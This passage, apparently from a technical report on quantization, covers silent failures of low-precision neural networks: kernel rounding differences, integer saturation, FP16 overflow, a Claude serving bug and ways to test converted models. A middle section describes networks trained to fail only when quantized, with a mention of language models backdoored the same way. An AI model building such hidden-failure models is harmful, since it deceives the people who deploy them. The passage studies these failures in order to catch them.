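An accelerator can also ignore the scales in the file. When Shin submitted the INT8 ResNet-50 for Qualcomm's Hexagon processor, it compiled and ran without an error, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The same file scored 75.3% on the Core i9, and an FP16 version scored 74.5% on the Hexagon. Shin concluded that Qualcomm's software had discarded the supplied scales, which would make the stored integers represent the wrong values. When Qualcomm's own tools quantized the original network, it scored 73.5%. Shin does not report which labels the broken version predicted,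 so it is unclear whether its predictions collapsed onto a few of them. The compiler for another NPU, made by DEEPX, rejected the same kind of file with an error, which prevents a developer from releasing a broken model.

### Two kernels for the same language model

Differences in rescaling can change whole passages of a language model's output. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, showed this on a single graphics card with vLLM, which has two INT8 kernels for the same operation. One comes from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library, and the other is written in Triton, a programming language for graphics chips. vLLM normally chooses between them automatically, but Chen ran each in turn, keeping the model, prompts and other settings the same.

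With Qwen3-1.7B, each kernel gave exactly the same text after a restart, but the two kernels gave different text for all 64 prompts. With Qwen3-8B, they differed on all 16 prompts.

To find the source, Chen fed both kernels the same integers from every INT8 layer of the two models:

| Scales | Identical layers, Qwen3-1.7B | Identical layers, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 8 of 196 | 10 of 252 |
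| Powers of two | 196 of 196 | 252 of 252 |

With the models' own scales, only about five output values in a million differed, and none by more than one BF16 step. With power-of-two scales, the differences disappeared. Multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent, so it adds no rounding error in either order, except for extremely small or large values. The differences must therefore come from the rescaling and not from the 32-bit totals.

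Chen then measured how often these tiny differences changed the next token. Both kernels received the same preceding text at each position, so an early change could not affect later ones. The most likely token differed at 769 of 16,384 positions, or 4.7%. Among the tenth of positions with the smallest margins, it differed at 34%. It never differed where the margin was above about 9 logits.

When a model generates text freely, each token depends on the ones before it, so one flip can change everything that follows. If flips were independent and each position had a 4.7% chance of one, a 64-token answer would have no flips about 5% of the time, and a 256-token answer almost never. This helps explain why none of the 64 longer answers matched.

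Even with the same kernel, 8.6% of tokens differed depending on whether the model processed the text all at once or one token at a time. Chen measured only whether the tokens matched, not the quality of the answers.

Floating-point sums are not exact. When Chen compared two kernels for FP8, the share of output values that differed rose from 8% for sums of 512 products to 53% for sums of 32,768. For INT8, it stayed at a few per million. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing only the system configuration, such as the batch size or the number of graphics chips, moved the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight BF16 reasoning model by up to 9%. Shin's perfect agreement in FP32 therefore does not mean that every floating-point model is portable.

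### Can power-of-two scales prevent the differences?

Chen first tried to make the two kernels agree by changing every weight scale in the model to the nearest power of two. The kernels then produced identical text, but the model's perplexity rose by 157%. In a follow-up, *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) found that nearly all of this increase came from a set-up mistake. The test had changed the scales without recalculating the integers, which made some channels' weights about a third larger or smaller.

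Rounding the original weights again with the new scales solved the problem. Perplexity changed by +0.32%, −0.28% and +0.48% for models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion weights, and the two kernels produced identical text for all eight prompts at each size.

Shin tried the same remedy on ResNet-50, and it reduced agreement between processors. The Raspberry Pi 5 and the Core i9 had agreed on 958 photographs. They agreed on 869 after Shin rounded every scale up to a power of two, and on 919 after rounding to the nearest power of two. Shin explains that the two kernels still rescale differently, and that larger steps make each difference larger. The output types also differ, since Chen's layers return BF16 values while Shin's round their results to 8-bit integers. The remedy works for Chen's two kernels, but a developer can't assume that it works for others.

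Chen's follow-up also shows why small rescaling errors are hard to catch. Chen deliberately added five kinds of rescaling fault to a kernel, such as truncating instead of rounding, and ran checks meant to show whether kernels are interchangeable. The checks missed four of the five because those faults moved each output by at most one BF16 step, and correct kernels can also differ by that much. With power-of-two scales, correct kernels must match exactly, so any difference indicates a fault. Chen withdrew the earlier claim that the checks could establish whether two kernels are interchangeable.

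### Sums that do not fit in 16 bits

Some older x86 processors can also get the total itself wrong. Their fast instruction for 8-bit arithmetic, PMADDUBSW, multiplies activations from 0 to 255 by weights from −128 to 127. It adds the products in pairs and stores each pair's sum in 16 bits, which can hold at most 32,767. Two products can reach

255 × 127 × 2 = 64,770

The instruction replaces any sum above the limit with 32,767, an effect called saturation. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra give the example of 200 × 90 + 210 × 90, which equals 36,900. The processor stores 32,767 instead, about 11% too little.

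Saturation also makes the total depend on the order of the products. Suppose a layer adds 30,000, 20,000, −25,000 and −15,000, which total 10,000. If the kernel pairs the first two and the last two, the sums of 50,000 and −40,000 saturate at 32,767 and −32,768, and the total is −1. If it pairs 30,000 with −25,000 and 20,000 with −15,000, nothing saturates and the total is correct.

Newer Intel processors have an extension called VNNI that avoids saturation by adding the products directly in 32 bits. The ARM kernels that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra examined do not saturate either.

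For processors without VNNI, the documentation of oneDNN, Intel's library of neural-network kernels, describes a workaround that halves the weights. ONNX Runtime's guide similarly recommends a reduced weight range. If weights stay between −64 and 64, which takes about 7 bits, the largest pair is

255 × 64 × 2 = 32,640

This just fits, but the weights lose one bit of precision. In the earlier rough estimate for a 50-layer network, that would raise the error at the output from about 6% of the signal to about 13%.

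The accuracy lost to saturation depends on the network, because saturation occurs only when large activations are multiplied by large weights of the same sign. Using a separate weight scale for each channel makes this more likely, since it stretches every filter's largest weight to 127. However, Shin's INT8 ResNet-50 scored 75.3% on the Core i9, which lacks VNNI, about the same as on ARM. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra did not test on any x86 processors, so their account is based on the documentation and the arithmetic.

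Saturation might explain some of the Core i9's disagreements in Shin's test, but not the 35 disagreements between the two ARM chips. It also fits poorly with the power-of-two result, because rounding the scales up makes the stored integers smaller. That should have made saturation rarer, yet agreement fell.

### When FP16 overflows

An FP16 model can collapse completely if its values exceed the type's limit of 65,504 and become infinite. Infinity minus infinity, infinity divided by infinity and infinity times zero have no defined result, so they give NaN ("not a number"). Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one overflow can spread through the following layers until every logit is NaN.

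The classifier still returns a label when all the logits are NaN. A simple search for the largest logit starts with the first label and moves to another only if its logit is larger. A "larger than" comparison with NaN is always false, so the search stays on the first label. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, returns the position of the first NaN, which is also the first label. In ImageNet's usual order that label is the tench, a freshwater fish, so the network would label every photograph a tench and have 0.1% accuracy.

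Overflow can also produce a constant answer without any NaN. Many transformers rescale their activations by dividing them by the square root of their average square. The square of 256 is 65,536, which is too large for FP16, so a single activation of 256 makes the average infinite if the software computes the squares in FP16. Dividing ordinary numbers by infinity gives 0, and the next layer receives zeros whatever the input was. Software can avoid this by computing the squares in FP32.

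Softmax can overflow even sooner, because it computes e to the power of each logit, and e^11.1 is above the FP16 limit. Programs normally prevent this by subtracting the largest logit from all of them first, so that no power exceeds 1. This does not help if the largest logit is infinite, because subtracting it from itself gives NaN.

The risk depends on the model. Rane's FP16 image networks kept nearly all their labels. Gemma 3 27B is more likely to collapse because its activations peak at 696,320, which would overflow in FP16 unless the software kept those values in a wider type. BF16 can represent these values, but Google Cloud's documentation for its AI chips (TPUs) states that values too large for BF16 also become infinite.

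### The token that Claude sometimes dropped

BF16 rounds more coarsely than FP32, so a program that mixes the two can produce inconsistent results. This happened in the software that runs Anthropic's Claude models on TPUs. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account of this fault and two unrelated ones that affected Claude at the same time.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Claude's software usually chooses at random from the smallest set of most likely tokens that covers 99% or 99.9% of the probability. At temperature zero, it should always choose the most likely token. Claude's software computed the probabilities in BF16, but parts of a TPU work natively in FP32. Google's XLA compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, is therefore allowed by default to run some operations in FP32 to save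 time.

As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most likely token sometimes did not, and the token could disappear from the list. As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010, which BF16 rounds to 0.4004. If one operation finds the maximum in FP32 and another keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that maximum, the most likely token is dropped because 0.4004 is less than 0.4010.

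In December 2024, Anthropic noticed the missing token at temperature zero and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers traced the problem to the compiler mixing precisions and rewrote the code that chooses tokens. They deployed the new version on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary.

Removing the workaround exposed a more serious fault. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the software used an approximate operation that may make mistakes among the least likely ones. When compiled for TPUs, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. This compiler fault caused the poor answers in late August. The precision mismatch had led to the workaround and to the rewrite that removed it.

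| Model | Evidence that the fault affected it | Anthropic reversed the change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Confirmed | 4 September |
| Claude Opus 3 | Users' reports matched the fault | 12 September |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Suspected, but engineers could not reproduce it | As a precaution, date not given |

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), gives slightly different dates, from 26 August to 5 September for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Neither document gives the share of requests affected. The fault did not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

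The fault was hard to find because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The result could also depend on which operations ran before or after, or on whether debugging tools were on. According to Anthropic, the code that reproduced the fault on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic's usual benchmarks, safety tests and early releases to a small group did not show the decline that users were reporting either. One reason was that Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so its final answer can still be right. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the fault appeared. The two other faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made it harder to connect the complaints to any one change.

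Anthropic replaced the approximate operation with an exact one and moved more of the calculation to FP32, accepting a small loss of speed. It also worked with Google's compiler team on a fix. To catch similar faults sooner, it developed evaluations that more reliably tell working software from broken software, and said it would continuously run quality checks on the systems that serve users.

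## A network trained to fail only when quantized

In *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization*, Frank and Ardis (2025), of Ohio State University and GE Aerospace Research, deliberately produced failures, unlike the accidental ones described so far. They found that two networks with the same design and nearly the same full-precision score could behave in opposite ways once quantized, with scores differing by more than 60 percentage points in the most extreme cases.

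### Training the two versions

The experiments used Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of about 7,200 photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, half for training and half for testing. Frank and Ardis first trained three smaller classifiers, ResNet-18, MobileNetV4 and RegNetX, to imitate a ResNet-50. They treated the ResNet-50 as an outside supplier's model whose answers are available but whose weights are not, a situation they consider common in defence work. The three imitations scored 88.0%, 88.0% and 85.5%.

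Each imitation was the starting point for a robust version and a brittle version. Each version had a policy, a small network that takes the photograph as input and sets the number of bits for each layer's activations, whereas ordinary dynamic quantization adjusts only the scales. The weights stayed at 16 bits, so nearly all the rounding error came from the activations.

Training adjusted each network together with its policy. Both versions had to reproduce the starting network's label probabilities at full precision. Once quantized, the robust version had to keep the starting network's label, and the brittle version had to give any other label.

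A policy could easily ruin a network by giving every layer very few bits. To prevent this, Frank and Ardis fixed the total number of bits for every photograph and gave the robust and brittle versions the same total. The policy can therefore only move bits from some layers to others. Their totals for ResNet-18 imply 20 quantized layers, so 130 bits is an average of 6.5 per layer.

### Same score before, different score after

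Frank and Ardis trained both versions in 27 settings, one for each combination of the three networks, three ranges of allowed bit widths and three totals. The table shows seven of these settings, with accuracy in percent and changes in percentage points.

| Network | Allowed bits | Total | Robust, full precision | Change when quantized | Brittle, full precision | Change when quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
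| ResNet-18 | 4 to 10 | Middle | 88.17 | −0.22 | 88.09 | −24.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 5 to 10 | Middle | 87.87 | +0.08 | 85.58 | −64.78 |
| RegNetX | 5 to 10 | Largest | 86.21 | +0.03 | 86.07 | −19.70 |
| RegNetX | 5 to 10 | Middle | 86.37 | +0.06 | 85.64 | −25.02 |
| MobileNetV4 | 5 to 10 | Smallest | 86.95 | −1.72 | 84.30 | −63.72 |
| MobileNetV4 | 3 to 10 | Smallest | 85.80 | −3.41 | 81.06 | −77.90 |
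| MobileNetV4 | 5 to 10 | Largest | 86.81 | +0.05 | 85.65 | −0.49 |

Frank and Ardis summarize that several brittle networks lost 10 to 65 points, while the robust ones lost less than 2. Across all 27 settings, 22 brittle networks lost between 11.7 and 77.9 points. Twenty-two robust networks lost less than 2 points or improved slightly, and the worst robust network lost 4.9.

The five brittle networks that did not lose 10 points all had the largest total number of bits, probably because more bits mean less rounding error. Four lost under 4 points. The fifth, a ResNet-18, scored only 19% at full precision, so its training had failed.

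Making a network brittle often lowered its full-precision score too. Of the 22 networks with large losses from quantization, ten scored within two points of their starting network at full precision. Seven were ResNet-18s, three were RegNetXs and none was a MobileNetV4. Quantization lowered the scores of these ten by 11.7 to 42.2 points. The networks with larger losses had all dropped by more than two points at full precision, but only someone who knew the starting network's score could notice the drop. A buyer who receives the ResNet-18 that scores 85.58% has no reason to suspect that it will score 20.8% once quantized.

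The most closely matched ResNet-18 pair, in the first row of the table, differed by 0.08 percentage points at full precision, or about three test photographs. After quantization, one version scored 87.95% and the other 63.70%.

The most damaged MobileNetV4 fell to 3.2% accuracy, close to the chance level of 2.7% for 37 labels. Frank and Ardis do not report which labels it gave. Its training required only that each answer differ from the starting network's, which is possible without collapsing onto a few labels.

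### The weights and the bit allocation

Frank and Ardis then swapped the policies among the ResNet-18 networks from the first row and added a random allocation with the same total. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Allocation of bits | Starting network | Robust network | Brittle network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network's policy | 87.92 | 87.95 | 87.08 |
| Brittle network's policy | 87.68 | 87.71 | 63.70 |
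| Random | 87.79 | 88.06 | 82.50 |

Most of the failure comes from combining the brittle weights with the harmful policy. The other two networks lost less than half a point with that policy, while the brittle network lost only 1.0 point with the robust policy and 5.6 points with random allocation. A developer who tested the brittle network with either the robust policy or random allocation would have seen a modest loss and missed the much larger one that the harmful policy causes.

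In another setting, the weights alone were enough to cause the failure. One pair of ResNet-18s had a minimum of 5 bits per layer and a total of 100 bits across 20 layers, so the policy had to give every layer 5 bits for every photograph. The robust network still gained 0.22 points, while the brittle one lost 23.64. A fixed 5-bit conversion with no policy should therefore do the same damage to the brittle network.

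### Which layers failed

To find which layers were sensitive to quantization, Frank and Ardis quantized the activations of some layers and left the rest at full precision. In separate tests, they did this for all the layers before a given point, all the layers after it, and single layers.

Accuracy broke down about three quarters of the way through ResNet-18 and in roughly the last tenth of RegNetX. In MobileNetV4, the damage started in the early layers. Frank and Ardis suggest that MobileNetV4's design for phones may explain the difference, but they did not test this. In all three networks, quantizing just one of the critical layers caused a large accuracy loss, so keeping those few layers at full precision could protect similar networks.

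In the brittle ResNet-18, quantization raised the share of activations at or near zero by 15 to 20 percentage points in layers 15 and 17, where the accuracy broke down. Frank and Ardis suspect that these layers have many small activations and a few large ones that stretch the scale, as the outliers in OPT-175B did.

For example, suppose a layer's activations run from 0 to 8 and most are below 0.25. With 10 bits, the step is 8/1,023, or about 0.008, so the small values are preserved. With 4 bits, the step is 8/15, or about 0.53, so every value below about 0.27 becomes 0. The policy can exploit this by giving the layer 4 bits and adding the six it saves to layers that barely benefit from them, which leaves the total unchanged.

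Extra zeros do not always reduce accuracy. Layer 18 of the robust network also gained many, and the network still kept its accuracy. Frank and Ardis propose setting ranges by percentile but did not test it.

### Looking for warning signs at full precision

Frank and Ardis looked for a way to spot a brittle network before quantizing it. They altered the test photographs in nine ways, including blur, noise, rotation and JPEG compression, and compared the robust and brittle ResNet-18s at full precision. The robust network tended to score higher than the brittle one as the alterations grew stronger, but the differences were small.

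This is weak evidence for a usable test. It rests on one pair of networks, and Frank and Ardis say more training runs would be needed to make the trend clear. The difference is also visible only when the brittle network is compared with a robust twin, which someone who receives a single network does not have.

### Whether it happens by accident

The study shows that a good full-precision score does not guarantee that a network will work when quantized. It cannot show how often ordinary networks fail this way, because these networks were trained to fail. The conditions were also unusual, with 16-bit weights and activations of 3 to 10 bits, and all the networks classified the same 37 breeds. The starting ResNet-18, which was not trained to fail, lost at most 0.35 points with any of the three allocations.

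Similar gaps also arise in ordinary training, as Armstrong found with the saved copies of Pythia-160m. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) reports that the error from 4-bit conversion also rose sharply late in the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight language model, while the full-precision model was still improving. In the paper's own training runs, models trained with different learning rates could perform equally well at full precision, while the one trained with the smaller rate had a larger quantization error.

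*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often conversion ruins a model that works at higher precision. It tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Seven (2.3%) solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit files of models with at most 4 billion weights, and 15% of the 48 such files failed.

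Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the models' original weights, and each had exactly the same weights as the published version, so these were faithful conversions that did not work. The converter had used no calibration data. Adding it raised the number of tasks Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved from 0 to between 76 and 113 at three of its four failing precision levels. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B still worked when converted without calibration, so the conversion method alone does not predict the failure.

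### Models that come from someone else

In the 2021 paper *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues showed that a model can be trained to work normally in floating point and fail only after quantization. The failure could be a general loss of accuracy or wrong answers on chosen inputs. A single altered model failed under several quantization methods, including some designed to be robust. Patodiya notes that other researchers have since shown the same for language models in GGUF files. Frank and Ardis describe their work as the first to demonstrate catastrophic failure from post-training quantization, but *Qu-ANTI-zation* came earlier, and Krishnamoorthi's MobileNets had already fallen to chance level by accident in 2018.

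Published scores from a model's full-precision version are therefore weak evidence of how a quantized copy will perform. Checking where the quantized file came from does not rule out a fault either. If the fault lies in the original weights, a faithful conversion will carry it over, and quantizing those weights again in the same way will produce an identical file.

Safety tests should also be repeated on the converted model, even when nobody has tampered with it. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) compared 51 combinations of language model and quantization setting. In nine of them, the model became much less likely to refuse harmful requests while its quality scores held steady. Among those nine, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points in the cases where AWQ or GPTQ had produced the 4-bit weights.

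A successful test applies only to the setup tested, as the exchanged policies showed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends comparing the quantized file's answers one by one with those of the exact model it was made from, and approving the file only for the software, hardware and kinds of task tested. A label such as "INT4" is not enough to identify a model, because files with the same label can differ in quantization method, calibration data and which layers are left unquantized.

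Even a careful comparison can miss a failure that affects only a few chosen inputs, because a test set is unlikely to contain them. Retraining the model was the only countermeasure Hong and colleagues tried that consistently removed the hidden behaviour.

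## What the cases have in common, and which tests catch them

Almost none of the failures described so far produced an error message. The converted network ran and returned valid-looking labels, and somebody had to notice that they were wrong. The failures differ in how many inputs they affect, which largely determines which tests will catch them.

| Case | Cause | Reach of the damage | What overall accuracy shows | Cheapest test that reveals it |
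|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and most language models | Ordinary rounding | Scattered, mostly near ties | A small loss or none | Compare answers with the original's, input by input |
| MobileNet, one weight scale per layer | Unequal weight ranges | Nearly all inputs | Chance level | Score 20 labelled photographs |
| OPT-175B, one scale per activation array | Outlier channels | Nearly all inputs | About chance level | Measure perplexity on a short text |
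| TensorFlow Lite on phones | Faulty kernels | Nearly all inputs | 0% on the phone, possibly normal in a simulation | Run two different photographs on the phone and compare the logits |
| ResNet-50 through three converters | Rounding and the choice of calibration images | Scattered, mostly near ties | 0.15 to 0.48 points lost | Compare answers on 200 small-margin inputs |
| One INT8 file on several processors | Kernels that round differently | Scattered | Little or no change | Run the same inputs on each processor |
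| FP16 overflow | Values above 65,504 | Up to all inputs | Chance level if every logit becomes NaN | Search the outputs for NaN and infinity |
| Claude on TPUs | Compiler fault | Scattered across requests | Anthropic's usual benchmarks missed it | Check the chosen tokens against an exact calculation, at the batch sizes in use |
| Networks trained to fail | Intent | Up to nearly all inputs | Normal at full precision, usually 12 to 78 points lower after quantization | Score the quantized network with the exact bit allocation it will use |

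A few inputs are enough to detect damage that affects every input. Krishnamoorthi's original MobileNet v1 would label about 14 of 20 random photographs correctly, while the converted model, at 0.1% accuracy, has a 2% chance of labeling any of them correctly. Twenty photographs may not reveal damage that affects only some inputs, because most answers stay the same.

The fault can be in the model file or in the program that runs it. A workstation simulation can reproduce a fault in the file but not one in a phone's kernels.

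No sharp line separates a noisy conversion from a broken one, since different converters damaged the same EfficientNet to very different degrees.

### Why overall accuracy is a weak check

Accuracy counts every input equally, so a common label can dominate it. Suppose a camera inspects 10,000 machine parts, of which 9,500 are sound and 500 are defective. If the network labels every part as sound after conversion, it misses every defect but still has 95% accuracy.

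| Network | Sound parts labelled correctly | Defective parts labelled correctly | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,250 of 9,500 | 300 of 500 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Collapsed | 9,500 of 9,500 | 0 of 500 | 95.0% | 50.0% |

The collapsed network misses every defect, yet its accuracy falls by only half a point, about what a network might lose in a successful INT8 conversion. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each label, falls to 50%, which is chance level for two labels.

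Newly correct answers can also offset newly wrong ones, leaving accuracy almost unchanged. When Dong and colleagues converted the attention arithmetic of Qwen3-8B directly to 4 bits, its score on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, went from 70.4% to 70.5%. But 122 answers changed, 43 of them from right to wrong.

A test that is too easy also misses damage. In the same experiments, the model had to find a planted sentence in texts of up to 40,000 tokens. The original and the 4-bit version both found it every time, although the 4-bit version's attention outputs differed from the original's by an average of 51.5% to 63.1%, depending on the text's length.

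Average accuracy can also hide large losses on particular labels. In 2023, *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization* measured this by converting two image networks to lower precision and averaging each result over 50 conversions with different calibration images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Bits | Average over all labels | Label that fell most | Label that rose most |
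|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v2 on ImageNet (10 of the 1,000 labels) | 8 to 6 | 72.0 to 70.2 | 94.0 to 85.6 | 62.0 to 65.7 |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 (all 10 labels) | 6 to 4 | 90.7 to 88.0 | 82.6 to 76.4 | 92.1 to 94.2 |

The CIFAR-10 result is more reliable than the ImageNet result. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per label, so the largest drop is about 62 images. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per label, so the drop from 94.0% to 85.6% is about four images, and a new validation set might show a smaller drop. Both rows concern precisions below 8 bits, where rounding does more harm.

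Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on one label falls. AdaRound, a method that learns whether to round each weight up or down, raised the average accuracy of the 6-bit MobileNet v2 from 70.2% to 72.0%, but accuracy on one of the ten listed labels fell from 70.6% to 67.2%.

Accuracy figures from different test sets are hard to compare. Shin scored eight model configurations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and on all 50,000. Scores on the small set were 8.41 to 10.39 points higher, with an average difference of 9.77. A developer who compared a published full-set FP32 score with an INT8 score from such a subset could overlook a loss of nine points. Even when both versions were scored on the same photographs, three measured quantization effects had opposite signs on the small and full sets.

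### Two inputs, then a count of the labels

The quickest test is to give the converted network two very different inputs, such as photographs of a dog and a ship, and check that the logits differ. Identical logits strongly suggest that the input no longer affects the output. The test doesn't need the original network or correct labels, so it can run on every device.

The program must check for NaN separately, because NaN is unequal to everything, including another NaN. A program that checks only whether two outputs differ would therefore pass a network whose logits are all NaN. The program should also compare logits rather than final probabilities, because 8-bit probabilities are often at the minimum or maximum of their range, as Yadav found on a microcontroller.

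The two-input test misses a network whose logits vary with the input but whose top label never changes, as in the earlier example of the shifted "dog" logit.

A developer can catch that failure by running the same unlabelled inputs through both networks and counting how often each network gives each label. If a label's count rises by 100, at least 100 inputs must have moved to it from other labels. Adding up all the increases therefore gives a minimum number of flips.

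In the machine parts example, the original network calls 550 parts defective (300 rightly and 250 wrongly) and the collapsed network calls none, so at least 550 answers changed. By the same rule, at least 96.5% of the answers from Cloe, the language model that nearly always answered "A", differ from its teacher's.

When labels are uneven, a few random inputs are not enough to detect collapse. The original network labels 94.5% of the parts sound, so even a copy that had not collapsed would label 20 random parts all sound about 32% of the time. A better test uses inputs to which the original gives different labels. Ten parts that the original labels defective would be enough to expose the collapse.

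Comparing label counts does not detect label changes that cancel out. If reduced precision changes the predicted label of 100 photographs from "cocker spaniel" to "golden retriever" and of another 100 from "golden retriever" to "cocker spaniel", both counts stay the same.

### Accuracy for each label

Measuring accuracy separately for each label, or averaging those figures into a balanced accuracy, would reveal the missed defects. Both measures require many correctly labeled photographs. If a network's true accuracy on one label is 85%, its score on 50 photographs will typically be off by about 5 points. Among 1,000 labels, some will appear to lose a lot of accuracy by chance alone, so a developer should retest the worst ones on new photographs.

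Per-label accuracy still misses changes that cancel within a label. If the model gets ten more dog photographs right but ten other dog photographs newly wrong, its accuracy for "dog" stays the same.

### Comparing answers with the original

A developer can find every flip in a set of inputs by running both networks on it, without correct labels. The developer can save the original's answers and reuse them for each new conversion. With correct labels, the developer can also tell which flips made a right answer wrong, which made a wrong answer right, and which replaced one wrong answer with another.

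The original and converted models must differ only in precision. Otherwise, changes with another cause will look like effects of the conversion. Rababah and colleagues report that Vicuna-7B, a chat model, scored 52% on a two-option test both before and after conversion to a 6-bit format. Both versions were right on only 29.4% of the questions, so about 45% of the questions changed between right and wrong. Two unrelated models that each scored 52% would both be right on about 27% of the questions.

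The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.31 to 9.24 on conversion to 8 bits, but was only slightly higher, at 9.35, at one of the 4-bit settings. If rounding were the main cause, going from 8 to 4 bits should have raised perplexity more than the conversion to 8 bits did, so rounding probably does not explain such a large change. A difference in the software or test set-up is a likelier cause. Running the original model in the same engine as the reduced-precision copies would test this.

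The comparison also misses mistakes that affect both versions equally. Shin found that a different way of resizing and cropping photographs changed accuracy by 1.07 points, about nine times the 0.12 points lost to quantization. If both networks receive the same badly resized photograph, they can give the same wrong answer.

Comparing only labels can miss errors in the scores. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* describes a case in LiteRT, whose static INT8 models return their outputs as 8-bit integers. An app that uses those integers without applying the scale and zero point gets the wrong values. The logits stay in the same order, so the label is usually right, but any rule that depends on the confidence, such as "ask a person if the confidence is below 80%", will work incorrectly.

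Testing on the 200 inputs with the smallest margins, as Rane did, makes mild damage easier to find. The test had a perfect record on text conversions, but there were only six, so the result is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%. The test also overstates how often ordinary users will see a change, because it selects the inputs whose predictions are most likely to flip.

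### Layers, calibration samples and processors

Comparing outputs layer by layer, as Qiu and colleagues did on phones, takes more storage and set-up but can locate a fault. It is much less useful for predicting how much each layer reduces accuracy. Shin measured the signal-to-error ratio of 21 layers and the effect of each on accuracy over all 50,000 photographs. The rank correlation between the two was −0.03, so noisier layers did not tend to reduce accuracy more.

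Testing parts of a network separately can mislead too. Shin converted DETR, a transformer that locates objects in photographs, and its detection score fell from 0.421 to 0.240. Converting only the image-processing half gave 0.265, and converting only the transformer half gave 0.239. Either conversion alone was enough to cause most of the loss, so restoring just one half to floating point would barely help.

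Repeating the calibration shows whether a result came from a lucky or unlucky set of images, but each repeat requires a new conversion and a new test. For MobileNet v2 at 6 bits, *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization* found that average accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points (one standard deviation) across 50 conversions. The accuracy for one label varied by 2.6 points with 32 calibration images and 2.8 points with 1,024. Using more images did not reduce the variation, so a developer who cares about that label has to test the file that will ship. Repetition cannot reveal a fault that every conversion shares, such as a broken kernel.

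The test that takes the most work is running the final model file inside the real app on every type of processor that will use it. Shin recommends this for INT8 models because no other test reliably reveals ignored scales, faulty kernels or rounding differences. One test can sometimes cover two chips if their outputs are already known to match, as Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found for INT8 outputs on two Raspberry Pi models.

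The developer should also measure speed. DETR kept its score on DEEPX's accelerator (0.438 before conversion, 0.439 after), mainly because the compiler left most of the transformer in FP32 on the host computer's CPU. That part took 911 of the 1,036 milliseconds per image. In another test, a missing library made a program run on the CPU instead of the GPU, which took 11.83 milliseconds instead of 0.41. Neither program reported an error.

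The app's own code can also cause the failure. In one of Shin's tests, an output array that shared memory with another array lowered accuracy to 0.14%, close to chance level, without any error message. A test that bypasses the app would miss this kind of mistake.

### How many inputs are enough

If a conversion flips a share *p* of all inputs, the chance that *n* random inputs include at least one flip is

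1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for several flip rates.

| Flip rate | 20 inputs | 200 inputs | 1,000 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | 99% | 598 |
| 2.4% | 38% | 99% | nearly 100% | 124 |
| 4% | 56% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 74 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the flip rate. This formula assumes that the test inputs resemble those the network will receive in use, but clean test photographs may not.

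Measuring a change in accuracy takes more inputs than finding a flip. If *g* answers become right and *l* become wrong among *n* inputs, the standard error of the change is about

√(g + l) / n

Rane's ONNX Runtime version of ResNet-50 gained 102 right answers and lost 114 among 7,854 photographs, a net loss of 0.15 points. The standard error is √216 / 7,854, or 0.19 points, so the 95% interval extends about 0.37 points on either side of that loss. If the two versions had each scored about 80% on separate sets of 7,854 photographs, the interval would extend about 1.25 points on either side. Testing both versions on the same photographs therefore makes the interval less than a third as wide.

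A small test cannot show that a loss is below a strict limit, even when both versions of the network are tested on the same photographs. In this example, 2.75% of the photographs changed between right and wrong. At that rate, a test of 1,000 photographs would give an interval of 1.03 points either way, so even a measured change of zero would not show that the true loss was below one point. If the measured loss were 0.5 points, a developer would need about 4,200 photographs to show this.

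### Acceptance rules

MLPerf, the industry's main speed benchmark for AI hardware, requires each system to reach a quality target, so that a company cannot gain speed by ruining the model. MLCommons, the organisation that runs it, publishes the targets for rounds up to version 4.1 in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. Most are a percentage of the FP32 model's score:

| Model | Original score | Rule | Lowest passing score |
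|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, image labels | 76.46% | 99% | 75.70% |
| MobileNet v1, image labels (first round only) | 71.68% | 99% | 70.96% |
| BERT-large, questions about a text | 90.87% | 99% or 99.9% | 89.97% or 90.78% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, mathematics problems | 73.78% | 99% or 99.9% | 73.04% or 73.71% |

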